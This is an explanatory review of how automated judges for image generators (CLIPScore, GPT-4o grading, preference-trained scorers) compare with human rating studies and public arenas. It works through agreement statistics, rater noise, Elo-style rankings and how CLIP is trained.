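# Automated judges for generative image models: CLIP similarity, GPT-4o grading and human studies compared

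## What is being judged, and how a judge is checked

A generative image model, or generator, is a program that produces a picture from a written description or changes an existing picture on request. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Gemini image models. To compare generators, developers need a judge, meaning anything that scores or ranks generated images, whether a formula, another AI model or a group of people. Papers that introduce a generator often report a gain of only two or three percentage points on a standard test (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, *GenEval 2*, 2025), so a fairly small error in the judge can make the wrong generator rank first. Researchers mostly treat human opinion as the standard and check automated judges against it.

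### Three tasks and three qualities

Text-to-image generation starts from words alone. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set of prompts. One prompt describes a cartoon cat in a professor's outfit, writing a book with a given title. The picture has to show the cat, the costume, the writing and the right lettering. The prompt doesn't specify the room, the light or the colour of the fur.

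Instruction-based editing starts from an existing image. For example, a user uploads a photograph of a street with a red car outside a house and types "make the car blue". A judge has to consider the original, the instruction and the result together, and most of the original should stay unchanged.

Personalised generation lies between the two. The user supplies a few photographs of a particular dog and asks for that dog on a surfboard. The scene is new, but an image of a different dog of the same breed would be a failure.

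Prompt alignment is whether the image shows what the text asked for. Perceptual quality is whether it looks natural and free of defects, regardless of the request. An image can easily have one without the other. A flawless photograph of an ordinary cat asleep on a lawn has high perceptual quality but almost no alignment with the professor prompt. A cartoon cat in academic dress, with the correct title on its book but two left paws melted into one, matches the prompt well but has low perceptual quality.

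Preservation is whether an edit leaves alone what the user did not ask to change, so it matters only when there is an original image. If the car turns a convincing blue but the house behind it loses a window, alignment and quality are fine but preservation is poor. Returning the photograph unedited would give perfect preservation but no alignment. In the dog example, the edit should preserve the dog's identity and change the background.

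Researchers who collect human ratings try to keep these qualities separate. *TIFA* (2023) asked raters to score images from 1 to 5 on how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, and to ignore image quality. Kamath and colleagues wanted only the answer about alignment, but asked a second yes-or-no question about quality so that raters would judge the two separately. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, ran the two annotations separately. Raters had to choose the better-looking image but could declare a tie on alignment, since two images can satisfy a prompt equally well.

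For edits, studies agree less on which faults belong under which criterion. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counts unrequested changes under "instruction following", so the missing window lowers that score. *EditScore* (2025) scores such changes separately, under "consistency". Two studies can therefore give the same edit different scores for following the prompt even if they agree about everything in the picture.

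### Three kinds of judge

The judge that needs the least computation is a similarity score. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, turns texts and images into lists of numbers called embeddings, and CLIPScore measures how closely the embedding of an image matches that of the prompt. For edited and personalised images, researchers compare the embeddings of two images in the same way. The result is called the CLIP-I score if CLIP makes the embeddings, or the DINO score if a vision model called DINO does.

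A multimodal grader is a general language model that accepts images. A researcher gives it the prompt and the picture and asks for a score, or gives it two pictures and asks which is better. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is the best-known grader, though newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can also grade images. Kamath and colleagues name four recent benchmarks that rely on GPT-4o, and advise against this because OpenAI keeps changing the model and could withdraw it.

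In a human study, people rate images on a scale or choose between them. This is slow and expensive. Raters also disagree with one another, and how much they disagree depends on how the question is asked.

Some judges are hybrids. A preference-trained scorer is a model fine-tuned on human choices between images to output a single number. A question-answering scorer, such as TIFA, computes a score from a vision-language model's answers to questions about the image.

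These judges do not all measure the same quality, so their scores are hard to compare. *GenEval* (2023), which introduced a widely used alignment test, criticised preference-trained scorers for combining beauty, realism and alignment in one number. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in people's overall verdicts: when raters call two edits equal, often one follows the instruction better and the other looks better. Alignment tests, by contrast, can overlook image quality. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples of distorted images that people rated low but that scored high on GenEval and another popular benchmark, DPG-Bench. Those examples come from developers presenting a rival judge, but one would expect this failure from a test that checks only whether the right objects are there.

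### Measuring agreement with people

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is useful when people and the judge score on different scales. Put the items in order by people's scores, then again by the judge's, and take the difference d between the two ranks of each item. With n items and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are exactly reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both measures need a small correction for ties. Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation coefficient, uses the scores themselves, so the spacing between them also matters.

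Pairwise accuracy is the share of image pairs on which a judge picks the image people preferred. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, for instance, provides 1,000 expert-annotated pairs for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation and editing. With 1,000 pairs, the measured accuracy is uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

Random guessing gets 50% of pairs right only if every pair must have a winner. *Omni-Reward* (2025) offers its test in two versions, one without ties and a harder one in which "tie" is allowed as an answer. Wu and colleagues put random guessing at 33% on one public set of edit comparisons and at 26% on another. An accuracy of 45% could therefore be well above chance or below it, depending on the test.

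Judges can also produce ties. A grader that gives whole marks out of ten will often score two images the same, and ordinary accuracy counts that as a miss whenever people had a preference. Liang and colleagues therefore report "decisive accuracy", which covers only the pairs on which the judge picks a winner. This is fairer to coarse scales, but it leaves out the pairs the judge could not separate, which are probably the hard ones, so the number of skipped pairs should be reported with it.

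The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) suits yes-or-no labels. If people have marked every image as right or wrong, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right image scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if three right images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the right image scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

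Figures of this kind depend heavily on which images are compared. VQAScore, which scores an image by asking a single question about the whole prompt, reaches an AUROC of 0.924 in Kamath and colleagues' study. On Liang and colleagues' image pairs, the corresponding figure is 0.70. The two studies used different prompts and labels, but a good part of the gap probably comes from how they chose the images to compare. Kamath and colleagues pooled images from eight generators, of which the weakest got 2.5% of the original prompts fully right and the strongest 31%. Liang and colleagues compared two images made from the same prompt, which is harder. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* made this complaint about the field in general, saying that researchers had validated their judges on images that were easy to tell apart and against weak competitors.

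Papers also commonly report several statistics side by side. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), which introduced VQAScore, has one table with AUROC for three datasets, pairwise accuracy for a fourth and binary accuracy for a fifth. The scores in that table can be compared down a column but not across a row.

None of these statistics measures whether the scores are too high or too low overall. Soft-TIFA, Kamath and colleagues' question-answering scorer, gives Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6% on whole prompts, where human raters gave it 31.0%. Yet it ranks their eight generators in nearly the same order as the human raters, with ρ of about 0.93 calculated from their scores. The scores are good enough for ranking the generators, but Gemini's would mislead anyone who wanted to know how often it succeeds.

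### Single images and whole generators

A judge's agreement with human judgments can be measured at the item level, on single images or pairs, or at the system level, on the ranking of generators after averaging each one's scores over many prompts. A judge can do well at one level and badly at the other.

Liang and colleagues measured how well automated scorers agreed with people on 2,000 image pairs and on the ranking of 16 generators. Against people's judgements of alignment, VQAScore got 0.70 on pairs and a ρ of 0.87 on the ranking. Against people's judgements of looks, HPSv3, a scorer trained on preferences, got 0.60 on pairs and a ρ of only 0.24 on the ranking.

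Averaging explains the first result. If a judge's errors are roughly random, they cancel over hundreds of prompts, so a judge that is mediocre on individual images can still compare generators well. Errors that always favour the same generators do not cancel. Liang and colleagues noticed that ImageReward, an older preference-trained scorer, gives high marks to vivid, high-contrast pictures even when the limbs are distorted. A generator with that style would gain a little on every prompt. Something similar may be behind HPSv3's poor ranking, though they do not test this.

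Even at the item level, a judge that is better at scoring single images can be worse at choosing between two. On the prompts that Wiles and colleagues designed to test individual skills, TIFA's scores correlate better with people's 1-to-5 ratings than those of PyramidCLIP, a relative of CLIP (ρ of 0.32 against 0.25). But PyramidCLIP correctly predicts which of two images people chose 70.7% of the time, and TIFA only 53.2%. Ties may be part of the reason, since TIFA averages a handful of yes-or-no answers and will often give two images the same score. In their third test, which ranked whole generators, plain CLIP sometimes placed the worse generator above the better one. Someone choosing a judge needs the result for the task they have in mind, but many papers report results for only one task.

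### The human ceiling

People do not fully agree with one another, so no judge can fully agree with all of them. The level of agreement among people is the practical upper limit for a judge, called the human ceiling.

When it was released, the original GenEval test matched human judgement on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the raters were unanimous. Some of its apparent errors were therefore on images that people disagreed about.

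Agreement among human raters, which sets the ceiling for an automated judge, differs by the quality being rated. Wu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha among trained annotators of 0.67 for instruction following and 0.60 for visual quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On ImagenHub, an older set of human-rated edits, they report a correlation of 41.84 between one person's ratings and another's, where 100 would be perfect. On the same scale, GPT-4o reached 38.21, GPT-5 40.85 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 41.62. Although these correlations are far below 100, the two newer graders agree with a person about as well as a second person does.

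Agreement between human raters is an imperfect ceiling for an automated judge. Low agreement may mean that the instructions were vague or the raters careless, in which case matching it is weak evidence that the judge is good. A judge can also exceed the ceiling if it is compared with the average of several raters, because an average is less noisy than one person's rating.

Agreement between two automatic judges cannot replace a human check, because two models that miss the same mistakes would also agree. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026), a benchmark for scientific figures, reports correlations of 0.58 to 0.63 between GPT-4o and Gemini over 46 image pairs. It has no human ratings yet, and it warns against treating its scores as calibrated until people have rated the figures.

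### Six generators and twelve photographic settings

*IMAGINE-E* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six generators on many tasks, including a set of prompts full of photographic terms such as long exposure, tilt-shift and double exposure. Researchers on the team and GPT-4o rated the images using the same scheme. Each image could get up to two points each for looks, realism, safety and match with the text, with double weight on realism and match. The total is scaled to a mark out of ten. These are the scores, with ranks in brackets.

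| Generator | People | CLIPScore | GPT-4o | d² for CLIPScore | d² for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 9.38 (1) | 28.49 (6) | 7.29 (3) | 25 | 4 |
| Midjourney | 8.68 (2) | 30.70 (1) | 8.61 (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Jimeng | 7.56 (3) | 29.93 (2) | 6.66 (6) | 1 | 9 |
| Ideogram 2.0 | 7.08 (4) | 28.88 (5) | 7.57 (2) | 1 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.87 (5) | 29.56 (3) | 7.01 (4) | 4 | 1 |
| DALL-E 3 | 5.90 (6) | 29.31 (4) | 6.87 (5) | 4 | 1 |
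| Sum | | | | 36 | 20 |

With n = 6, the denominator n(n² − 1) is 210. For CLIPScore, ρ = 1 − 216/210, or −0.03. For GPT-4o, ρ = 1 − 120/210, or 0.43. Counting pairs of generators gives a similar result. CLIPScore orders 8 of the 15 pairs as the human ranking does, about as many as expected by chance, and GPT-4o orders 10 that way.

Lei and colleagues nevertheless describe both judges as relatively consistent with the human ratings. Perhaps they were focusing on the top of the rankings, where both judges put Midjourney first and people put it second. They describe CLIPScore in much the same way on a newspaper-layout task, where its ρ is only 0.09 but its first choice matches people's.

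Six generators are too few to show that GPT-4o is a better judge of photographs than CLIPScore. Of the 720 possible orders of six generators, 151 have a ρ of 0.43 or more with the human order, so a random order would do at least as well as GPT-4o about a fifth of the time. With six items, ρ must be at least 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level (two-sided). One generator also accounts for most of CLIPScore's disagreement with people. People ranked FLUX.1 first and CLIPScore ranked it last, which contributes 25 of the 36 in CLIPScore's sum of squared rank differences. Without FLUX.1, CLIPScore does better than GPT-4o, with a ρ of 0.70 against 0.40.

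The two judges also assessed different things. GPT-4o answered the same questionnaire as the human raters, while CLIPScore estimates how well an image matches its text, which makes up a third of the human score. Lei and colleagues computed CLIPScore on a small sample of prompts and warn that the results may be partly random.

Other tables in the same study show that such figures vary widely between tasks. GPT-4o's ρ with human judgments is 0.83 on images of physical events, such as a glass hitting the floor, and about −0.88 on mock pages of academic papers. Those are extremes among some twenty tasks, and each is based on the same six generators and one or two prompts.

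## Human preference studies: designs, noise and bias

Most human studies use a rating scale, a checklist for each element of the prompt, a side-by-side choice, or a public arena where people vote on anonymous outputs. In the photographic test, the human ranking of the six generators came from a questionnaire that members of the research team filled in. The same researchers might have ranked the generators differently with another questionnaire, and strangers choosing between pairs of images might have too.

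### Rating scales

With a rating scale, each person scores one image at a time. Wiles and colleagues asked raters to score how consistent an image was with its prompt from 1 to 5, or to answer "unsure" if the prompt was unclear. Rating is quick, and researchers can add a new generator later without showing anyone the old images again. But people interpret the scores differently, especially when only the two ends of the scale have labels.

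Ku, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ImagenHub*, tried to solve this with fewer marks and a written rule for each. They tested about 30 models on seven tasks, with 100 to 200 test cases per task. Three people rated each model, some of them workers from the recruitment site Prolific and some of them the researchers themselves. For each image, the protocol goes like this:

1. The rater gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each condition the image had to meet, such as the text instruction and the original photograph. The lowest of these marks is the semantic consistency score, SC.
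2. The rater gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for perceptual quality, PQ. An unrecognisable subject or serious artefacts mean a 0, and moderate artefacts a 0.5.
3. The overall score is the geometric mean, √(SC × PQ). A model's score is the average over its images.

In the red car example, if the car turns blue (1) but the house loses a window (0.5), SC is 0.5. If the picture is otherwise clean, PQ is 1 and the overall score is √0.5, or about 0.71. An unedited photograph gets an SC of 0, so its overall score is also 0.

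Combining the quality and consistency scores with a geometric mean instead of a plain average changed the ranking of real models. Text2Live, an early editing model, often returned its input untouched, and averaged 0.82 for quality but 0.02 for consistency. CycleDiffusion averaged 0.56 and 0.17. A plain average would put Text2Live ahead, 0.42 to 0.365, but the geometric mean puts CycleDiffusion ahead, 0.14 to 0.02.

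The team had first tried a scale with an extra mark for perfect images, but raters agreed less. A scale with only 0 and 1 pushed the scores to extremes. With the three-mark scale, raters can't score an excellent image higher than a good one. That mattered little in 2023, when about three quarters of the models scored below 0.5 overall, but it would matter for today's generators.

### Checklists and side-by-side choices

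A checklist breaks the prompt into parts, so it shows where an image fails. Wiles and colleagues tried two kinds. In one, raters clicked every word of the prompt that the image did not match. In the other, they answered questions that software had generated from the prompt. Clicking words took only about 30 seconds longer per image than rating it on the 1-to-5 scale.

Generated questions can be wrong. For a prompt that asked for no cars, the software produced a question about whether there were cars. Raters who checked the prompt word by word gave all four generators full marks, but three of them scored only 0.5 on the generated questions.

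In a side-by-side study, the rater sees two images made from the same prompt and picks the better one. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, write that this is usually easier than rating images on a scale and tends to produce more consistent answers, but they chose a rating scale. An image can win a comparison just because the other image is weak, and results from different years are hard to compare once the older comparison images are out of date.

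Wiles and colleagues, who ran all the designs on the same four generators, found the opposite about consistency. These are their Krippendorff's alphas, averaged over the generators for the first three designs and over pairs of generators for the last:

| Design | Prompts from existing datasets | Prompts written to test skills |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| List of questions | 0.66 | 0.73 |
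| Scale from 1 to 5 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Side by side | 0.45 | 0.49 |

This probably reflects the difficulty of the task rather than people being bad at comparing images. Two images made from the same prompt may both deserve a 4, and they are harder to tell apart than a hopeless failure and a perfect match, for people and automated judges alike. Still, each individual verdict is very noisy in a side-by-side study with three raters per pair, as here.

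### When the design picks the winner

More worryingly, which generator won in this study sometimes depended on the design. On the prompts from existing datasets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat Google's Imagen when raters judged the prompts word by word (0.86 to 0.74) and when they used the 1-to-5 scale (0.67 to 0.60). Imagen won when raters answered questions (0.84 to 0.76) and when they compared images side by side. All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), so a larger sample would not have resolved the conflict.

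Raters' uncertainty may partly explain this. When they judged these prompts word by word, they answered "unsure" 44% of the time for Imagen and 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some prompts were also hard to judge. One asked for a bottle of Irn-Bru, which a rater has to recognise as a Scottish soft drink, and another asked for "a futuristic sculpture".

The choice of prompts also affected the ranking by average rating. The generator SDXL came first on prompts from existing datasets, and Muse came first on prompts that test skills, but SDXL's lead over Muse was not statistically significant.

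As a remedy, Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which raters agreed reasonably well. Every design then gave the same ranking on the remaining skill prompts, but some conflicts persisted on the others. One drawback is that the removed prompts may be harder and may be closer to what users ask for. The study took 40 raters 2,675 hours to produce about 108,000 answers, so few teams could repeat it for each new generator. Wiles and colleagues recommend that teams with small budgets use at least one design that rates images singly and one that compares them.

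### How closely two raters agree

Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, used the ImagenHub ratings to calculate how well one person's marks correlate with another's. For images from Stable Diffusion XL, Pearson's r was 0.60 for semantic consistency and 0.50 for perceptual quality. For DeepFloyd IF, another generator, the correlation was about the same for consistency, at 0.59, but only 0.31 for quality.

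One suggested reason people disagree more about quality is that eyesight, screen resolution and leniency vary. The text-to-image results fit this, with an average rank correlation of 0.50 for consistency and 0.36 for quality. In instruction-based editing, however, the correlation was lower for consistency (0.42) than for quality (0.51). This is probably because four of the eight editors almost never followed the instruction and had average consistency scores of 0.04 or less. When nearly every image gets a zero, the few exceptions determine the correlation, so it can be low even when raters agree about most images.

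Averaging over several raters reduces the noise. If two raters correlate at r, and their errors are independent, the average of k raters should correlate with the average of another k at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Averaging the scores of three raters increases reliability from 0.60 to 0.82, or from 0.50 to 0.75. Reaching 0.8 takes four raters when the reliability of a single rater is 0.50, but nine when it is 0.31. Adding raters does not reduce errors that raters share, such as a common liking for bright colours.

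### Vague questions and careless work

Otani and colleagues examined 37 papers on text-to-image generation, most of them from 2017 to 2022. Seventeen had no human evaluation. Many of the other 20 used fewer than 100 images per model. Only four gave the number of ratings per image, three gave the raters' pay, and none reported how well the raters agreed, so readers could not tell which studies were careful.

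Their experiments show how much the missing details matter. In one, crowd workers rated 200 captioned images, half real photographs and half from Stable Diffusion. With ordinary questions and labels about general quality, alpha was 0.07 for alignment and 0.18 for realism. With more specific wording, which for example asked whether an image looked real or AI-generated, alpha rose to 0.26 and 0.39. Better wording takes almost no extra effort, but it narrows the question, since an oil painting can be excellent without looking like a photograph.

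They also varied who could take the job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The right-hand columns give the average realism ratings out of 5.

| Requirement | Alpha, realism | Alpha, alignment | Seconds per task | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 past tasks, at least 99% approved | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| The same, plus an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
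| The same, plus a short skills test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Amazon's "Master" status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The workers in the top row had excellent records, but they were the fastest and barely agreed with one another. They also made Stable Diffusion look much better than it was. The gap between real and generated images was about one point in their ratings and nearly two in the Masters' ratings. Carelessness can therefore add noise and also shrink real differences, which helps the weaker generator. Otani and colleagues also saw many submissions that seemed to come from automation tools.

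Screening workers has drawbacks. The skills test shrank the pool of workers and slowed the study. Workers can fake their location with a VPN, and Amazon does not clearly explain how it chooses its Masters. Results from a study limited to a few English-speaking countries describe only the preferences of people there.

Even with Masters, agreement depended on the prompts. Alpha was 0.41 for realism and 0.48 for alignment on everyday photo captions, but 0.13 and 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts with rare words and misspellings. A screening rule that works on easy prompts may not be enough for the difficult ones, which researchers most want to use to compare new generators.

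Sample size also matters. The team needed more than 100 prompts to tell their four generators apart consistently, and they estimated that a stable ranking of competing models would take over 500. When they sampled only a few ratings per image, Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than real photographs on alignment. Their study of everyday photo captions collected 15,000 ratings in 30 hours at five cents each, or $750 before fees. Most laboratories can afford that, so cost alone hardly explains samples of under 100.

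### Attractive images and accurate ones

If raters give only one overall rating, an attractive image can beat an accurate one. ImagenHub reports separate scores for consistency and quality. DALL-E 3 beat Midjourney on consistency (0.79 to 0.67) but trailed it on quality (0.79 to 0.92), and their overall scores were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.73. Someone who wants a diagram with the right parts should choose differently from someone who wants a striking poster, but they couldn't see this from a single overall rating.

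The obvious remedy is to ask about the two qualities separately, but this takes longer, and someone still has to decide how to combine the answers. Choosing the geometric mean involves a judgement about how much failure on one quality should count, and the ranking can depend on that choice, as it did for Text2Live. Raters may also not judge the two qualities independently, since someone who loves an image may be lenient about a missing object. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

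### What experts see

Two qualities are too few for judging graphic design. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers compare posters, logos, presentations and similar work from four generators. The criteria, developed through pilot studies with designers, include visual hierarchy (the order in which a layout draws the eye), colour harmony and mood. Typography was judged once for whether the requested words were present and correctly spelled, and once for font choice, spacing and alignment. A checklist made from the prompt would catch misspelled words but not unattractive typography.

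The designers agreed more than chance would predict on all nine criteria. Their ratings of typography and spatial accuracy had about twice as much shared signal as their ratings of colour harmony, which may be more a matter of taste. But their agreement on overall preference was weak, with an alpha of only about 0.19. One designer marked 3% of images as having major elements unrelated to the prompt, and another marked 26%. The study shows which distinctions professionals make, but not how often ordinary raters would miss them, because no crowd rated the same images.

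Zhu and colleagues paid the designers about $90 an hour for 13 to 16 hours each. That comes to roughly $13,000 for 21,600 comparisons, or 60 cents per comparison, twelve times what Otani and colleagues paid per task. They got five opinions on each pair. Experts are probably worth the expense when the product is for professionals or when the fault takes training to see. A screened crowd should be enough for questions such as whether there are three dogs in the picture.

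### From votes to ratings

Side-by-side votes say which image won, and a statistical model turns them into a score for each generator. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each generator a strength s, and the chance that A beats B is s_A / (s_A + s_B). Arenas report the strengths on the scale of Elo, the rating system used in chess, by setting s = 10^(R/400), where R is the rating. The formula then becomes

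P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

For a 100-point lead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25) ≈ 0.562, so P = 1/1.562 ≈ 64%, and the leading generator loses about 36% of the time.

A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once to find the ratings that make the observed results most probable, whereas chess ratings are updated after every game. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the ratings as the coefficients of a logistic regression that predicts the winner. Two generators can be rated relative to each other even if voters never compared them directly, as long as they have common opponents. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1,200 in one arena can't be compared with a rating of 1,200 in another.

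How many votes does it take to show that a lead is real? With n votes and no true preference, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√n. A 52% win rate is significant at the 5% level when 1.96 × 0.5/√n is no more than 0.02, which gives √n = 49 and n = 2,401. The same sum for other gaps gives:

| Rating gap | Win rate | Head-to-head votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | about 50 |
| 50 | 57% | about 190 |
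| 14 | 52% | about 2,400 |
| 4 | 50.6% | about 29,000 |

These are minimum figures. If the true win rate is 52%, a study with 2,400 votes has only an even chance of a significant result, because half the time the observed rate will fall below 52%. The study needs about 4,900 votes for an 80% chance.

The calculation also assumes that votes are independent. If each person casts 50 votes, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.02, the variance of the estimate rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02, or about 2, and the study needs about twice as many votes. Recruiting more people and taking fewer votes from each reduces this problem, but costs more in screening and training.

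Ties complicate the ratings further, because the basic model assumes that every vote picks a winner. If 24 of 100 voters prefer A, 16 prefer B and 60 see no difference, discarding the ties gives A a 60% win rate, equivalent to a 70-point lead. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 54%, or a 28-point lead, from the same votes.

Zhu and colleagues did not allow ties. If raters who see no difference pick at random, the result is again 54% on average, with some extra noise. If they tend to click on the left-hand image instead, the result is biased, but researchers can cancel this bias by randomising the sides. Wiles and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which A does not win, because they counted a generator as better only if raters chose it more often than both its rival and "unsure".

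### The main image arenas in late 2026

In a public arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees two images from anonymous generators and votes before learning which generators made them. The company Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the best-known one. According to its *FAQ*, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model because the model has a good record with paired comparisons, its ratings are efficient to compute, and it is easy to extend with other factors.

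Arena's (2026) leaderboard for art prompts, published on 29 November, lists 88 models and 953,510 votes. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst is first with 1,422 points and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst is second with 1,418. By the formula above, people would prefer the leader's image 50.6% of the time, so the two are practically level.

To show such near-ties, Arena reports a "rank spread" beside each rank, the best and worst positions compatible with all the models' confidence intervals. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) listed one Google model with 649,795 votes and an interval of only ±3 points, but a rank spread from fifth to tenth because the scores of neighbouring models were so close. Other models near the top had far fewer votes, including one with 5,388. LMArena's open-source ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, includes a reweighting step meant to treat models with few votes fairly.

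Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, now uses a more controlled design. In 2024, anyone could vote in its image arena, and voters could see a personal ranking after 30 votes. Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena* reported over 45,000 votes. By late 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, only evaluators the company has screened can vote. They must view both images for a minimum time, and they see short hints about what to check. The side on which each image appears is random.

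Artificial Analysis staff select the prompts, all in English, and spread them evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and interface design, and nine abilities, such as lettering and anatomy. A separate ranking covers editing, where a model should make specific changes and leave the rest of the image alone. The company warns that its confidence intervals may be slightly too narrow because it calculates them as if every vote were independent.

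Each month the leaderboard retires prompts on which the higher-rated model does not win more often than chance. This saves votes, and changing the prompts makes it harder for developers to tune a model to them. But some of the retired prompts may be ordinary requests that all the generators now handle well. Without those, the ratings probably exaggerate how much the choice of generator matters to an average user. The rule also favours prompts on which votes match the existing ranking.

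### Who votes, and on what

Visitors to an open arena are self-selected and choose their own prompts, so the mix of prompts can decide which generator wins, even if the generators stay the same. Suppose generator A beats generator B in 70% of votes on posters and 40% of votes on portraits. If half of the prompts are for posters and half are for portraits, A wins 55% of votes and leads by 35 Elo points. If only a fifth are for posters and the rest are for portraits, A wins 46% and trails by 28 Elo points.

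The mix changes in practice. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the image rankings have included votes from Agent Mode since 26 October. Those votes may come from different kinds of request, although readers can filter for them. Voters also differ between arenas. Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) built *FlagEval-Arena* specifically for a Chinese audience.

Artificial Analysis uses fixed prompts and screened evaluators, which removes much of this self-selection. But the company then decides what counts as a typical request, and outsiders know little about whose taste the ranking reflects. An advantage of open arenas is that people judge images they asked for. Publishing results by category helps in both cases, but each category then has fewer votes and wider intervals.

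Voters may also respond to surface style. LMSYS (2024), the research group where Arena began, added the length and formatting of answers to its chatbot regression, so that a model would not gain rating points just by writing long answers full of headings. An image version would have to measure features such as contrast or colour saturation, and correcting for them could penalise a generator for using colour well, which is part of what people are voting on.

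Developers have strong reasons to do well in these rankings. In August 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) introduced the model by citing its rank and its 79-point gain over its predecessor, which corresponds to winning about 61% of direct comparisons between the two. By late November the model ranked seventh on the art leaderboard, though the August rank covered all kinds of prompt.

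*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Arena's chatbot rankings, documents undisclosed private testing from which only selected scores were made public. It also found that proprietary developers had more access to arena data than open-source ones, which makes it easier to tune a model to the arena's voters. Selecting scores inflates ratings even without such tuning. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with an interval of ±8 points, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 6 points above its true level. That is more than the gap between first and second place on Arena's art leaderboard. Collecting fresh votes for the released version would remove this advantage but delay the announcement.

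## CLIP image-text similarity: how it is computed and what it misses

Otani and colleagues needed 30 hours to collect 15,000 crowd ratings. Computing 15,000 CLIP similarity scores takes about four minutes at the speed *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports for one consumer graphics card. This speed is probably the main reason papers on image generators still report the score. Most of the score's weaknesses come from how OpenAI trained CLIP.

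### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, which produce embeddings of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them together on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. A training step goes like this:

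1. The networks turn a batch of 32,768 images and their captions into embeddings.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. That makes about a billion values, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs.
3. For each image, it turns the similarities into probabilities. If vᵢ is the embedding of image i and cⱼ that of caption j, the probability of the true caption is pᵢ = exp(t cos(vᵢ, cᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(t cos(vᵢ, cⱼ)). The scaling factor t also changes during training, up to a limit of 100. The program does the same for each caption across all the images.
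4. It adjusts both networks slightly to make the true pairs more probable.

CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict the words of each caption in order. It learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words a caption contained, in any order. Switching from predicting words to matching captions with images made training another four times as efficient. Matching is easier because CLIP only has to find "which text as a whole is paired with which image".

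However, CLIP can match a caption correctly without using all of it. If a photograph shows a black dog and a white cat, the other 32,767 captions in the batch will almost never include one about a white dog and a black cat. Radford and colleagues collected the pairs by searching for 500,000 terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term, so a single term supplied on average fewer than two pairs per batch. The words "dog" and "cat" are therefore usually enough to find the right caption. If the right caption has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the photograph, all the others have 0.10 and t is 100, the right caption's probability is already 99.99%. Further training on this photograph would change almost nothing, even if the embeddings did not record which animal was black.

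Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how well CLIP and similar models find the right caption for each image after the words of every caption in two standard datasets are shuffled. In a separate test, they cut the images into pieces and rearranged those instead. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions and images. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that even perfect training would not necessarily fix this insensitivity to order, because some text encoders that reach the best possible result on CLIP's objective still confuse a caption with its altered version.

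### From cosine to CLIPScore

CLIPScore rescales the cosine similarity between the embedding c of a text and the embedding v of an image:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and most values lay between 0 and about 0.4. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5, which stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. They used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and put the words "A photo depicts" before each caption, which slightly improved agreement with people.

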